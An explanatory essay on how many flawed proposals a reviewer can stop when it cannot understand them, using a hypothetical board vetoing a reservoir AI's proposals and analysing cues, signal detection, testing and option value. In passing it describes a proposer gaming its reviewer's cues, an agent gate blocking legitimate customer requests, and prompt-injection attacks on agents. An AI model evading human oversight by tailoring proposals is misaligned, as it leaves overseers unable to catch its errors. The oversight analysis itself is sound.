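# How many errors can a veto catch when the person holding it does not understand the proposal?

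## What does it mean to veto a proposal you do not understand?

A veto is the power to refuse a proposal without the power to change it. People often hold one over matters they cannot judge. Shareholders vote on mergers whose accounts they could not audit, patients sign consent forms for operations they could not describe, and councillors pass engineering schemes on the word of the engineers. People now also approve or refuse actions proposed by AI systems, which may foresee the consequences better than they do. The protection a veto gives depends on how many bad proposals the person stops and how many good ones they refuse.

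In a hypothetical case, an AI system manages a region's reservoirs and may not act until a board of citizens approves. The board can approve or refuse a proposal, but it cannot amend it or attach conditions. Most weeks the proposals concern water levels and pumping schedules, but today the AI proposes to release an engineered microbe that feeds on the toxic algae in the upper reservoir. The microbe breeds and the reservoir drains into a river, so nobody can undo the release. The file is four hundred pages of population models and gene sequences.

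In this case the AI is the proposer and the board is the reviewer. A proposal is flawed if carrying it out would have worse consequences than refusing it, and sound otherwise. The comparison with refusal matters because the algae are poisoning people's water, so a release with some bad side effects may still be the better choice. The definition depends on outcomes, not on how well the plan was made, so a careful plan that would turn out worse than refusal through bad luck counts as flawed.

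### What a reviewer can go on

Suppose the board includes a retired microbiologist. She could work through the chapter on gene transfer and find that the model omits a common river bacterium. She would be evaluating the content by redoing part of the AI's work and getting a different answer. Another member has fished below the dam for thirty years and knows that the old spillway leaks every spring, which no sensor records. He can contribute this fact without knowing any biology, but somebody has to tell him that the plan depends on a sealed spillway, so even local knowledge is useful only with some understanding of the proposal.

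The remaining members have neither, and must rely on cues, which are signs a reviewer can read without understanding the content. As a rough test, a cue is something the board would still know if the whole technical file were in a language none of them read. The microbiologist would have nothing to assess, and the fisherman would never learn that his spillway mattered. But the board would still know that microbes breed, that the university's ecologist had advised against the release, and that the covering letter asked for an answer by Friday.

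A veto without understanding is an approval or refusal that rests on cues alone, and it is the subject from here on. Real boards mix cues with local facts and patches of expertise, which makes it hard to see how much the cues contribute. The three main ones are these:

- Irreversibility: nobody can undo the action, or only at ruinous cost. Refusing keeps the choice open for a better-informed board next year. That is a point about what a mistake would cost, and it does not show that irreversible proposals are mistaken more often than others.
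- Disagreement: advisors who do understand the subject, human or machine, give the board contradictory advice. The board cannot tell which of them is right, but it can tell that at least one of them is wrong.
- Urgency: the proposer asks for a faster decision than matters of this kind usually get. Haste leaves everybody less time to find a mistake, and a proposer with something to hide has a reason to hurry. Some emergencies are real, though, and a late approval can be as bad as a refusal.

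No cue proves that a proposal is flawed, but a cue is useful to the extent that it appears more often on flawed proposals than on sound ones. Those two frequencies determine the share of flawed proposals the board stops (the catch rate) and the share of sound ones it rejects.

### Why people want the signature

Arguments for human oversight usually assume that the overseer understands the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), says people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against biased or mistaken automated decisions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) collect the hopes behind this view, which are that people are better than machines at weighing ethical considerations and social norms and at judging unusual cases. A board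 that does not understand a proposal can do little of this. The EDPS also warns against a less creditable motive for involving people, which is to have somebody to blame.

Lawmakers have written the demand into statute. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must deliver such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

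- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something like it.

The reservoir board could hold the powers to override and to stop, and it could remember that people rely on machines. But it lacks the understanding and correct interpretation that the drafters plainly expected overseers to have to some degree. Article 14 also does not impose a general duty of prior approval. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have separately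 confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed and will not move automatically if the technical standards are late again.

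Annex III includes critical infrastructure, but infrastructure software counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The 2026 regulation narrowed that term to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Software that only optimises performance or makes a service more efficient does not qualify. Article 14 would therefore probably apply to the reservoir AI if its makers sold it as flood protection, but probably not if they sold nearly the same program as a way to cut pumping costs.

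Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce requirements for human involvement that are similar to the EU's but less specific, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

### What a reviewer needs in order to be effective

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which a bored or exhausted monitor may lack. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk.

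The reservoir board meets most of these conditions. Its refusal stops the release, and its members are alert and drink the water themselves, but they lack knowledge. The EDPS gives an example of the opposite failure: Ofqual, the exams regulator that standardised school grades by algorithm in 2020, after which about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to change how the algorithm would work in practice.

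Sterz and colleagues allow an overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, provided they know enough to achieve their objectives. The board knows which action averts the risk, since it has only one to choose, but it does not know whether there is a risk to avert. It could still meet the condition without reading the file if cues separated flawed proposals from sound ones well enough. Otherwise it would fail, however conscientious its members were. Deciding whether the board meets the definition therefore requires measuring how well the cues separate the two.

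Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective exactly when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. On this view, a well-meaning board that knows too little to be effective is not morally responsible for the outcome either, which is awkward for anyone who wants the board mainly to bear responsibility.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They write that people can intervene only if they can recognise when action is needed and have the control to carry it out. Poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely or less severe. By that standard, a weak veto could still be useful, since a board that missed most flawed proposals but stopped the few disastrous ones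 would have reduced harm.

### Formal and real authority

The board can have the last word on a proposal without effectively controlling the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Their main claim is that real authority depends on who has the information. A principal (the boss, or here the board) can always overrule her subordinate, but she will rationally refrain when he is much better informed and their aims do not diverge too far.

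The argument runs as follows. There are several possible projects, which look identical until somebody investigates. At least one of them is bad enough that an ignorant principal would never pick a project by herself. The subordinate learns what all of them are worth with probability $e$, and the principal with probability $E$. Her best project is worth $B$ to her, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the subordinate's favourite project goes ahead, she can expect $\alpha B$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

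$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E),$$

where $g_P(E)$ is what it costs her to investigate. The middle term describes rubber-stamping. She has learned nothing, he has learned everything and proposes his favourite, and she approves it because $\alpha B$ is more than zero.

Suppose $B$ is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.6. In the simplest version of the model, his proposal is then also her best project six times in ten, and worth nothing to her the other four. Approving brings her 60 on average, and refusing brings her 0. She should approve even if $\alpha$ is 0.05. Their preferences need not match often, as long as his favourite projects do her no harm on average.

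That last condition matters most. In the simplest version, the subordinate never proposes anything worse than doing nothing, so a bare veto would be useless even to a principal who understood everything, because she could only replace a worthless project with no project. A veto is useful only where some proposals are worse than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge this in a footnote, where they add a project that would harm the principal. An uninformed principal can then use her authority by refusing everything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project.

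This works only with what they call hard information, which the other side can verify without effort. The reservoir board cannot check a proof about gene transfer, so to the board even a correct proof is soft information, a bare suggestion. With nothing else to go on, the board should approve if it thinks the AI's proposals do more good than harm overall, and refuse if not. Cues matter because they let the board approve some kinds of proposal and refuse others. All projects look alike to Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, but the board can see that this one is irreversible and last week's was not. It may be reasonable to trust all the AI's proposals about pumping schedules but not those about microbes.

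Their model also suggests why the board's ignorance may last. A subordinate volunteers information that makes it easier for the principal to investigate only if he gains from her understanding. He gains only if $\beta$, the share of his own best benefit that he would get from her favourite project, is greater than $e$, his chance of knowing the answer himself. For a proposer that nearly always knows the answer, $e$ is close to 1, so it does better with an ignorant reviewer unless their interests almost coincide. Whether an AI system has anything like a private benefit is debatable, but a training objective that differed from what the board wants could play the same part in the equations.

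Reviewers may approve nearly everything because they have good reason to trust the system. The EDPS describes other reasons operators defer: they feel unqualified to challenge a specialised system, or they fear the consequences if they override it and it turns out to have been right. A record of near-total approval, which is common, therefore doesn't show whether reviewers trusted the system for good reason or felt unable to challenge it. Regulators have begun to consider more than whether a human signs off. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems considers a system's actual influence on employment decisions, so a system may still count as high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

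### The assumption of an untailored proposal

Treating the board as a detector of outward signs also assumes that the proposer does not tailor its proposals to those signs. We assume the reservoir AI does not split an irreversible release into steps that each look reversible, pick advisors who will agree with it, or time its submissions to its own advantage.

Aghion and Tirole sketch an example of how the meaning of a cue can shift once the proposer reacts to the reviewer. A principal who is short of time investigates less and approves more readily, so a subordinate with a project she would dislike might hold it back until late. The principal may then learn to treat lateness as a warning and look harder.

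This can happen without anyone intending it. If the developers trained the reservoir AI on the board's past votes and rewarded approvals, training would favour proposals that lack the features the board tends to reject, whether or not those proposals were sounder. Catch rates based on the assumption are therefore probably too high for a proposer that has learned what the board looks for.

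## How is the error-catching power of a veto measured?

Suppose the reservoir board votes on fifty proposals a year for twenty years, and 20 of those 1,000 proposals are flawed. The base rate, which is the share of all proposals reaching the board that are flawed, is then 2%. Suppose also that somebody who knows how every proposal would have turned out sorts the votes afterwards. Nobody could really do this, but it makes the definitions easy. Every vote ends up in one of four boxes:

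| | Board refuses | Board approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound proposals | 59 | 921 | 980 |
| Total | 71 | 929 | 1,000 |

The catch rate, $h$, is the share of flawed proposals that the veto holder refuses, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false rejection rate, $f$, is the share of sound proposals that the veto holder refuses, here about 59 of 980, or 6%. Both rates are hypothetical.

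Neither rate means much alone. A board that refused six proposals in ten by lot would also stop about 12 of the 20 flawed ones, but it would refuse about 588 sound ones and have no ability to tell the two apart.

### Strictness and discrimination

Statisticians and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s for problems like this. For example, a listener has to say whether a faint tone was present, and background noise sometimes sounds like a tone. For the board, a flaw corresponds to the tone and a refusal to "yes, I heard it".

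The theory assumes that the observer reduces the evidence to a single quantity, its strength. For the board, this is how alarming a proposal looks, judging by the cues. Both sound and flawed proposals vary in how alarming they look, but flawed ones look more alarming on average if the cues are informative. If each group is drawn as a bell curve with the same spread, the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, $d'$. The board refuses every proposal that looks more alarming than a threshold it chooses. It can move the threshold, but doing so doesn't change $d'$.

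The distance follows from the two rates. Let $z(p)$ be the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. The board refuses 6% of sound proposals, so its threshold lies 1.55 standard deviations above the peak for sound ones. It refuses 60% of flawed proposals, so the same threshold lies 0.25 below the peak for flawed ones. The peaks are therefore about 1.8 apart, and in general

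$$d' = z(h) - z(f).$$

Suppose the board now becomes stricter or laxer while its cues stay as they are, so that $d'$ remains 1.8:

| False rejection rate | Catch rate | Flawed proposals stopped (of 20) | Sound proposals refused (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 6 | 10 |
| 6% | 60% | 12 | 59 |
| 20% | 83% | 17 | 196 |
| 50% | 96% | 19 | 490 |

Plotting the catch rate against the false rejection rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from a board that refuses nothing to a board that refuses everything. As a board becomes stricter, it moves along its curve and rejects more sound proposals for each additional flawed one it catches. Raising the false rejection rate from 1% to 6% stops six more flawed proposals but also rejects 49 more sound ones. Raising it from 6% to 20% stops fewer than five more flawed proposals and rejects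 another 137 sound ones.

Better discrimination puts the board on a higher curve. With a $d'$ of 2.5, it would catch 83% of flawed proposals while refusing only 6% of sound ones. A stricter board and a more perceptive board can therefore have the same catch rate, and only the false rejection rate distinguishes them.

The bell curves are an idealisation. Three yes-or-no cues can occur in only eight combinations, so a board that relies on them has few possible thresholds, and its curve of $h$ against $f$ is a handful of points. The rates $h$ and $f$ are calculated directly from counts and do not depend on the bell curves.

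### Applying the theory to people who oversee AI

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight can't reliably reduce risk unless people reliably detect errors. They propose using signal detection theory to understand what helps or hinders detection. Sensitivity is how well people detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect either.

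They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count the errors a reviewer caught. The reservoir board needs a standard too, and here the standard is how a proposal compares with refusal. If the town instead called every proposal that killed fish flawed, the same votes would give different values of $h$ and $f$.

Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers collect cues until they have enough evidence to step in. This goes wrong if the relevant cues are unavailable, unnoticed or misread. A board that doesn't understand the proposals can train itself to notice and weigh cues, but its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell flawed proposals from sound ones, is limited by how much the available cues differ between the two.

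Experiments that separate the two quantities suggest that thresholds move more easily than sensitivity. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, taught participants a rule for which employees deserved a pay rise, then had them flag a company panel's decisions that might be biased for or against someone. Some decisions denied a rise, which harms the employee, and others granted one. Greater harm had a large effect on participants' readiness to flag a decision but only a small effect on their ability to tell biased decisions from fair ones. Judging pay decisions is very different from judging microbes, but a board that hears how many people a release could poison may well react in the same way, refusing more proposals without getting better at telling which ones are dangerous.

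Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found an even cleaner separation, though their reviewers were AI systems. Five language models had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that were supposed to meet several criteria. Half the recommendations failed exactly one criterion, and the models could always see a customer review that exposed the fault. The researchers varied the account of the work behind each recommendation, from none to a long walkthrough claiming that every point had been verified.

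In the condition where the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% as the accounts grew longer, because the reviewers became more likely to reject. False rejections rose from 39% to 60%, while the reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors throughout and $d'$ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The shift toward rejection was large in three models and slight in the two made by Anthropic. The incriminating evidence was always in view, so the result doesn't show what a long explanation does when the flaw is hidden, as it is for the reservoir board.

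### Why accuracy misleads

If 20 of 1,000 proposals are flawed, a reviewer who approves everything is 98% accurate but catches no errors. The reservoir board correctly refuses 12 proposals and correctly approves 921, so its accuracy is lower, at 93%, even though it catches 12 of the 20 flawed proposals.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Compared with the rubber stamp, the board makes one more correct decision for each flawed proposal it stops and one fewer for each sound proposal it refuses, so it is more accurate only if more than half of its refusals are correct. Almost no reviewer achieves that when flaws are rare, and here there are 49 sound proposals for every flawed one. A manager who rewards accuracy will therefore end up rewarding people for approving everything.

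The rate of agreement with the AI has the same defect. The board agrees with the AI on 93% of proposals, but a board that refused 7% of them at random would have the same rate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises research on AI-assisted decisions for focusing on performance and reliance, because neither shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people require before they decide.

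### How likely is a refused proposal to be flawed?

The precision of a veto is the share of refused proposals that were flawed. For the board it is 12 out of 71, or about 17%. The board refuses 60% of flawed proposals and only 6% of sound ones, but there are so many more sound proposals that most of the proposals it refuses are sound.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general relation. It is simplest in odds, the ratio of flawed to sound. Write $p$ for the base rate. Out of $N$ proposals, the board refuses $hpN$ flawed ones and $f(1-p)N$ sound ones. Dividing one by the other gives

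$$\frac{\text{flawed}}{\text{sound}}\ \text{among refusals} \;=\; \frac{h}{f}\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The last fraction is the odds, before anybody votes, that a proposal is flawed, here 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The fraction $h/f$ is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the board refuses a flawed proposal as a sound one. Here it is 60% over 6%, or 10. The odds after a refusal are therefore 10 to 49, so 10 out of 59 refused proposals, or 17%, are flawed.

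The same formula works for a single cue. If advisors contradicted each other on 60% of flawed proposals and 6% of sound ones, a contradiction would raise the odds of a flaw tenfold. A cue that appeared equally often with flawed and sound proposals would have a ratio of 1 and would not change the odds, even if it seemed alarming.

The share of refusals that are correct depends on both the reviewer's likelihood ratio and the base rate of flawed proposals. If one proposal in five were flawed, the same board, behaving the same way, would be right in 71% of its refusals. If one in 500 were flawed, it would be right in about 2%. So as a proposer improves, its reviewer looks worse. When critics fault a review body for refusing mostly good proposals, the cause may be that bad ones are rare.

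An approval is also evidence about whether a proposal is flawed. The board approves 40% of flawed proposals and 94% of sound ones, a ratio of about 0.43. The flawed share therefore falls from 2% of all proposals to 0.86% of those the board approves.

### When is a veto worth having?

A precision of 17% can be excellent or terrible, depending on the stakes. Let $L$ be the loss the board avoids, on average, by refusing a flawed proposal, and let $G$ be the gain it forgoes by refusing a sound one. Compared with approving everything, the board saves $h \times p \times L$ per proposal and gives up $f \times (1-p) \times G$. The veto is worth having when

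$$h\,p\,L \;>\; f\,(1-p)\,G, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{L}{G} \;>\; \frac{f}{h}\times\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With the board's numbers, the right-hand side is 49 divided by 10, so $L$ must exceed about 4.9 times $G$, because the board refuses 4.9 sound proposals for every flawed one. If a typical sound proposal would save €10,000 in pumping costs, the flawed ones that the board stops must do more than about €49,000 of damage each on average. A bad pumping schedule might not do that much damage, but a microbe that ruins the river certainly would.

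$L$ and $G$ are averages over the proposals the board refuses. A board that stops only small blunders and lets disasters through therefore has a low $L$, whatever its catch rate. If the sound proposals it refuses include a cure for the poisoned water, $G$ is very high.

A board could also refuse everything. That would stop the 8 flawed proposals it now lets through but lose the 921 sound ones it now approves, which is worthwhile only if $L$ is more than about 115 times $G$. When the ratio of $L$ to $G$ is between 4.9 and 115, voting on the cues beats both approving everything and refusing everything. Without any cues, the board would do best to approve everything when the ratio is below 49 and refuse everything when it is above 49. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal faced this choice.

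A board can pass the break-even test without having chosen the best threshold. In signal detection theory the threshold is a likelihood ratio, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the best one as whichever maximises the expected payoff. A board using that threshold would refuse a proposal whenever its cues are more than $(1-p)G/(pL)$ times as common on flawed proposals as on sound ones. With the bell curves above, refusing 6% of sound proposals is ideal when $L$ is about 15 times $G$.

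If $L$ were only 5 times $G$, the board's net benefit over the 1,000 votes would be about $1G$. If it relaxed its standard until it refused 1.5% of sound proposals, it would catch only 36% of the flawed ones, but its net benefit would rise to about $21G$. A lower catch rate can therefore be an improvement, although this is hard to explain to the public after a disaster.

Chen and colleagues did a similar calculation for their AI reviewers. Longer accounts made the reviewers more suspicious, cutting missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raising false rejections from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, this change was worthwhile only if a missed error was at least about 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. At the board's base rate of 2%, a missed error would have to be more than 700 times as harmful.

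### What the board never finds out

All of this arithmetic requires $h$, $f$ and $p$, which the board's own records can't supply. When the board refuses a proposal, nobody learns how it would have gone. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a bank, which sees whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer, which sees how a candidate performs only after hiring them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that in bail decisions, detaining a defendant makes it impossible to see what that person would have done if released. Nobody can recover the missing outcome from the data without extra assumptions.

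The reservoir board's minutes would list 71 refused proposals and 929 approved ones, 8 of which went badly. If none of the refused proposals was flawed, the catch rate was zero. If all 71 were, it was 71 out of 79, or 90%. The minutes are consistent with both rates and with any in between. The members' sense of having prevented disasters isn't evidence for any of these rates, since they would feel the same whatever the rate was.

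Even after an approval, we can observe only part of what matters. If the board allows the microbe and fish die, we can count the dead fish, but not the people the algae would have poisoned if the board had refused. Past experience is a fair guide to what refusal would have meant for routine proposals, but people can argue for years about what it would have meant for something nobody has done before.

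The gap also stops the board from improving. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes as one thing that helps overseers interpret cues correctly, and a reviewer gets no such feedback on refusals. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem in a program that decides which of an AI system's candidate actions go ahead and then learns from the results. In the worst case, the program gives an action a low score and blocks it, so no outcome can correct the score. A board that rejects an advisor's proposals because it wrongly distrusts her could likewise go on distrusting her indefinitely.

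The remedy proposed there is to guarantee every candidate some minimum chance of going ahead. A bank can do this by lending to a few applicants it would normally turn away, and a reservoir board could do the same with pumping schedules. But the board could hardly release a microbe it thought dangerous to find out whether it was right. The method works for minor, reversible mistakes, where a veto matters least.

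Statistical methods can help with this measurement. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, writes that evaluation is difficult because the data come from the same decision system that people want to improve, and he welcomes new estimation methods that researchers have tested in criminal justice. But these methods need many cases, and the board has few.

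### How little a good record proves

Flaws that the veto misses are discovered later if the damage is visible and people trace it to the right decision, but very few flaws get through. At fifty votes a year, the board lets through one flawed proposal every two and a half years on average, so about two years in three pass without a failure.

A board that approves everything lets through one error a year on average, and still has a clean year more than a third of the time. A clean year is less than twice as likely under the good board, so a town can learn very little about its board from one year's results.

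Even if the all-knowing bookkeeper existed and told the town that the board had refused 12 of 20 flawed proposals, 20 cases would be too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%. Those cases would also have taken two decades of votes to collect, and by then the proposer, the board's membership and probably the reservoir would have changed.

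### Testing with planted errors

Nobody can calculate the catch rate from the votes alone, so someone has to test for it. In a planted-error test, the testers mix proposals they know to be flawed into what the reviewer sees, count how many of them the reviewer refuses, and make sure that nobody carries out any planted proposal the reviewer approves. The testers don't have to wait for rare flaws to turn up, and they know that every planted proposal should be refused.

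A useful test includes proposals known to be sound as well as flawed ones, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything gets a perfect score. Jakob and colleagues criticize most earlier experiments on spotting discrimination for showing people only a few scenarios, often just one, and rarely including any without discrimination.

The test also needs many sound proposals. Suppose the testers use 100 flawed and 100 sound proposals, and the board refuses 60 of the flawed and 6 of the sound. The catch rate is then known fairly well, at roughly 50% to 70%. But the false rejection rate $f$ could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Because the board's break-even loss is proportional to $f$, it could be anywhere from $2G$ to $10G$, even if the catch rate is exactly 60%.

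Test conditions can also shift the threshold. People who expect more flaws generally refuse more readily, so a board that meets a flaw in every second test proposal will probably refuse more proposals, both flawed and sound, than it does in ordinary weeks. In theory this shift changes $h$ and $f$ but not $d'$, so testers have good reason to report all three.

Reviewers may also catch more errors just after seeing an obvious one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on people working with an AI agent, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a test with many flaws close together would overstate how many errors a reviewer normally catches.

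Planted errors give an incomplete measure of a reviewer who relies only on outward cues. Suppose a tester takes a sound proposal and corrupts one figure on page 312 of the technical file. The flawed version is just as irreversible as the original, the same advisors said the same things about it, and the deadline has not moved. A board that reads only these cues must treat the two versions alike, so its catch rate will equal its false rejection rate and its $d'$ will be zero. That result is correct for errors of this kind, but it is not evidence about flaws that tend to come with haste or disagreement among experts, because the tester has removed the link between the flaw and its symptoms.

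A fair test of cues needs proposals whose flaws and outward signs arose together. Old proposals with known results can supply these, but their results are known because an earlier reviewer approved them. If that reviewer rejected whatever looked alarming, few of the remaining proposals will show warning signs.

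## Does rejecting irreversible proposals catch errors?

The reservoir board could refuse every proposal that nobody can undo. This rule would protect the river from a disastrous microbe, but it would not make the board any better at finding mistakes, because knowing that a proposal is irreversible helps the board judge how much harm a mistake would do, but not how likely a mistake is.

Suppose 30% of flawed proposals and 30% of sound ones are irreversible. Of the board's 1,000 proposals, the rule rejects 6 of the 20 flawed ones and 294 of the 980 sound ones. The catch rate and the false rejection rate are both 30%, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the board would do equally well, on average, by rejecting 300 proposals at random.

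The rule can still save money because it blocks the proposals where mistakes are expensive. Suppose a flawed irreversible proposal does €5 million of damage on average, and a sound one brings €40,000 of benefit. A flawed reversible proposal costs €20,000 to put right, and a sound one brings €10,000. Refusing all the irreversible proposals prevents €30 million of damage and gives up about €12 million of benefits. Refusing all the reversible ones would prevent €280,000 of damage and give up almost €7 million of benefits. With a likelihood ratio of 1, a veto breaks even when the loss from a flawed proposal, $L$, is 49 times the benefit of a sound one, $G$. Here $L$ is 125 times $G$ for irreversible proposals and twice $G$ for reversible ones.

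The board can also use irreversibility to decide how much other evidence it needs before refusing a proposal. If the average damage were only €1 million, refusing every irreversible proposal would cost more than it saved. The board should then refuse an irreversible proposal if its other cues are at least about twice as common on flawed proposals as on sound ones. For a reversible proposal, they would have to be about 25 times as common. If a warning sign is 10 times as common on flawed proposals, the board should therefore refuse the microbe but not the pumping schedule.

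### Are irreversible proposals wrong more often?

The equal shares of 30% are an assumption, and the true share of mistakes among permanent steps could be higher or lower. Nobody can rehearse a permanent step at full scale, so proposers have less experience to learn from and may make more mistakes. But people also tend to check permanent steps more carefully before proposing them.

Tests on AI agents, which are AI systems that act by running programs and using online services, give some evidence. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that blocks an agent's action unless the gate finds a sequence of steps that should undo it. They tested it with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and scored task completion from 0 to 1. The average score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, four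 of the weaker agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18. At the shop, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and the gate blocked 150 of its attempts to process a return and 103 to process an exchange, both of which customers legitimately ask for.

Kang and colleagues did not record which blocked actions were mistakes, so we can't calculate a catch rate from their data. But they compared the full gate with a version that refused nearly every change an airline agent tried to make. Refusing nearly everything raised the score by 0.087 and the full gate raised it by 0.080, a difference well within the margin of error. So sorting changes by reversibility had no detectable benefit over refusing nearly all of them, as expected if the likelihood ratio were close to 1. The weaker agents probably gained because more of their proposals were flawed.

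Deliberate attacks may be different, since an attacker usually wants something permanent, such as a payment or a copy of private data. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including some where attackers had hidden instructions in material the agent would read. The researchers could link 29 of the successful attacks to a specific action. A rule that flags every action that changes something would have flagged 18 of these 29 actions (62%) and 1,895 of the 8,761 actions in harmless runs (22%), a likelihood ratio of nearly 3. But many of the harmless actions only read something, so the ratio doesn't show that permanent changes are more suspect than temporary ones.

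A stricter rule, which also treated sending data out as irreversible once the agent had read any, flagged all 29 actions and only nine more harmless ones. All 11 additional catches depended on counting web page visits as possible leaks.

### Why waiting can be better than deciding

Economists have an argument for caution about irreversible proposals that holds even if these are no more error-prone than others. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, developed it separately. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they overlook that they could decide later and know more.

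The microbe can illustrate the argument. Suppose releasing it brings €2 million of clean water this year and €10 million in later years. There is a 20% chance that it also does €30 million of damage to the river, all of it in later years. The board could release it now, refuse it forever, or wait a year. The table gives the value of each choice in millions of euros:

| Choice | Microbe harmless (80%) | Microbe harmful (20%) | Average |
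|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 12 | −18 | 6 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, learn which it is, release only if harmless | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, release anyway | 10 | −20 | 4 |

A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares the first two rows and favors release, since 6 is more than 0. But waiting is worth 8 if the board learns the answer in the meantime. Waiting gives up €2 million of clean water and avoids a net loss of €20 million in one case out of five, which saves €4 million on average.

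Economists have two names for these gains, which Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry is the value of learning, given that the choice has been preserved. Here it is 4, the difference between waiting with and without an answer. The option value used in finance is the net value of preserving the choice, which here is 2.

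The argument holds only under three conditions. The outcome must be uncertain, since a board that already knew the microbe was harmless would gain nothing by delay. The decision must be irreversible. If the board could remove the microbe after a year at no cost, it would do best to release it now and see what happens, which is worth 10 on average. Waiting must also bring information. In its chapter *Quasi-option value*, the OECD stresses that delay gains nothing if ignorance cannot be resolved.

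Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices, which are the only choices a veto offers. The result holds less generally when people can choose how much to do. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it can also fail when people are very reluctant to give up present benefits for later ones, as a town might be if it had no other drinking water.

The value of keeping an option open varies from case to case. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered far less than valuation choices, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries.

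### What does a reviewer who will never understand gain by waiting?

In the last row of the table, the board waits, learns nothing, and loses €2 million compared with releasing the microbe now. Any reviewer who cannot follow the proposal seems to be in the same position, because they will understand next year's file no better than this year's.

But a board can learn whether a microbe is harmful without learning why. The AI could put the microbe into a sealed pond with local fish for a year, and the members could then count the dead fish. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the trial would turn soft information into hard information, which the board can check for itself. The trial would help the board even if the AI already knew the answer.

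The trial can be worth waiting for even if it misses some harmful microbes. Suppose it never condemns a harmless microbe and exposes a share $q$ of harmful ones. Waiting is then worth $4 + 4q$ million euros on average, which is better than the 6 million from immediate release only if $q$ is more than a half. So before postponing a decision, the board should ask what it will be able to see next year that it cannot see now, and how often that would expose a bad proposal. If nobody can name anything, postponing the decision amounts to refusing the proposal.

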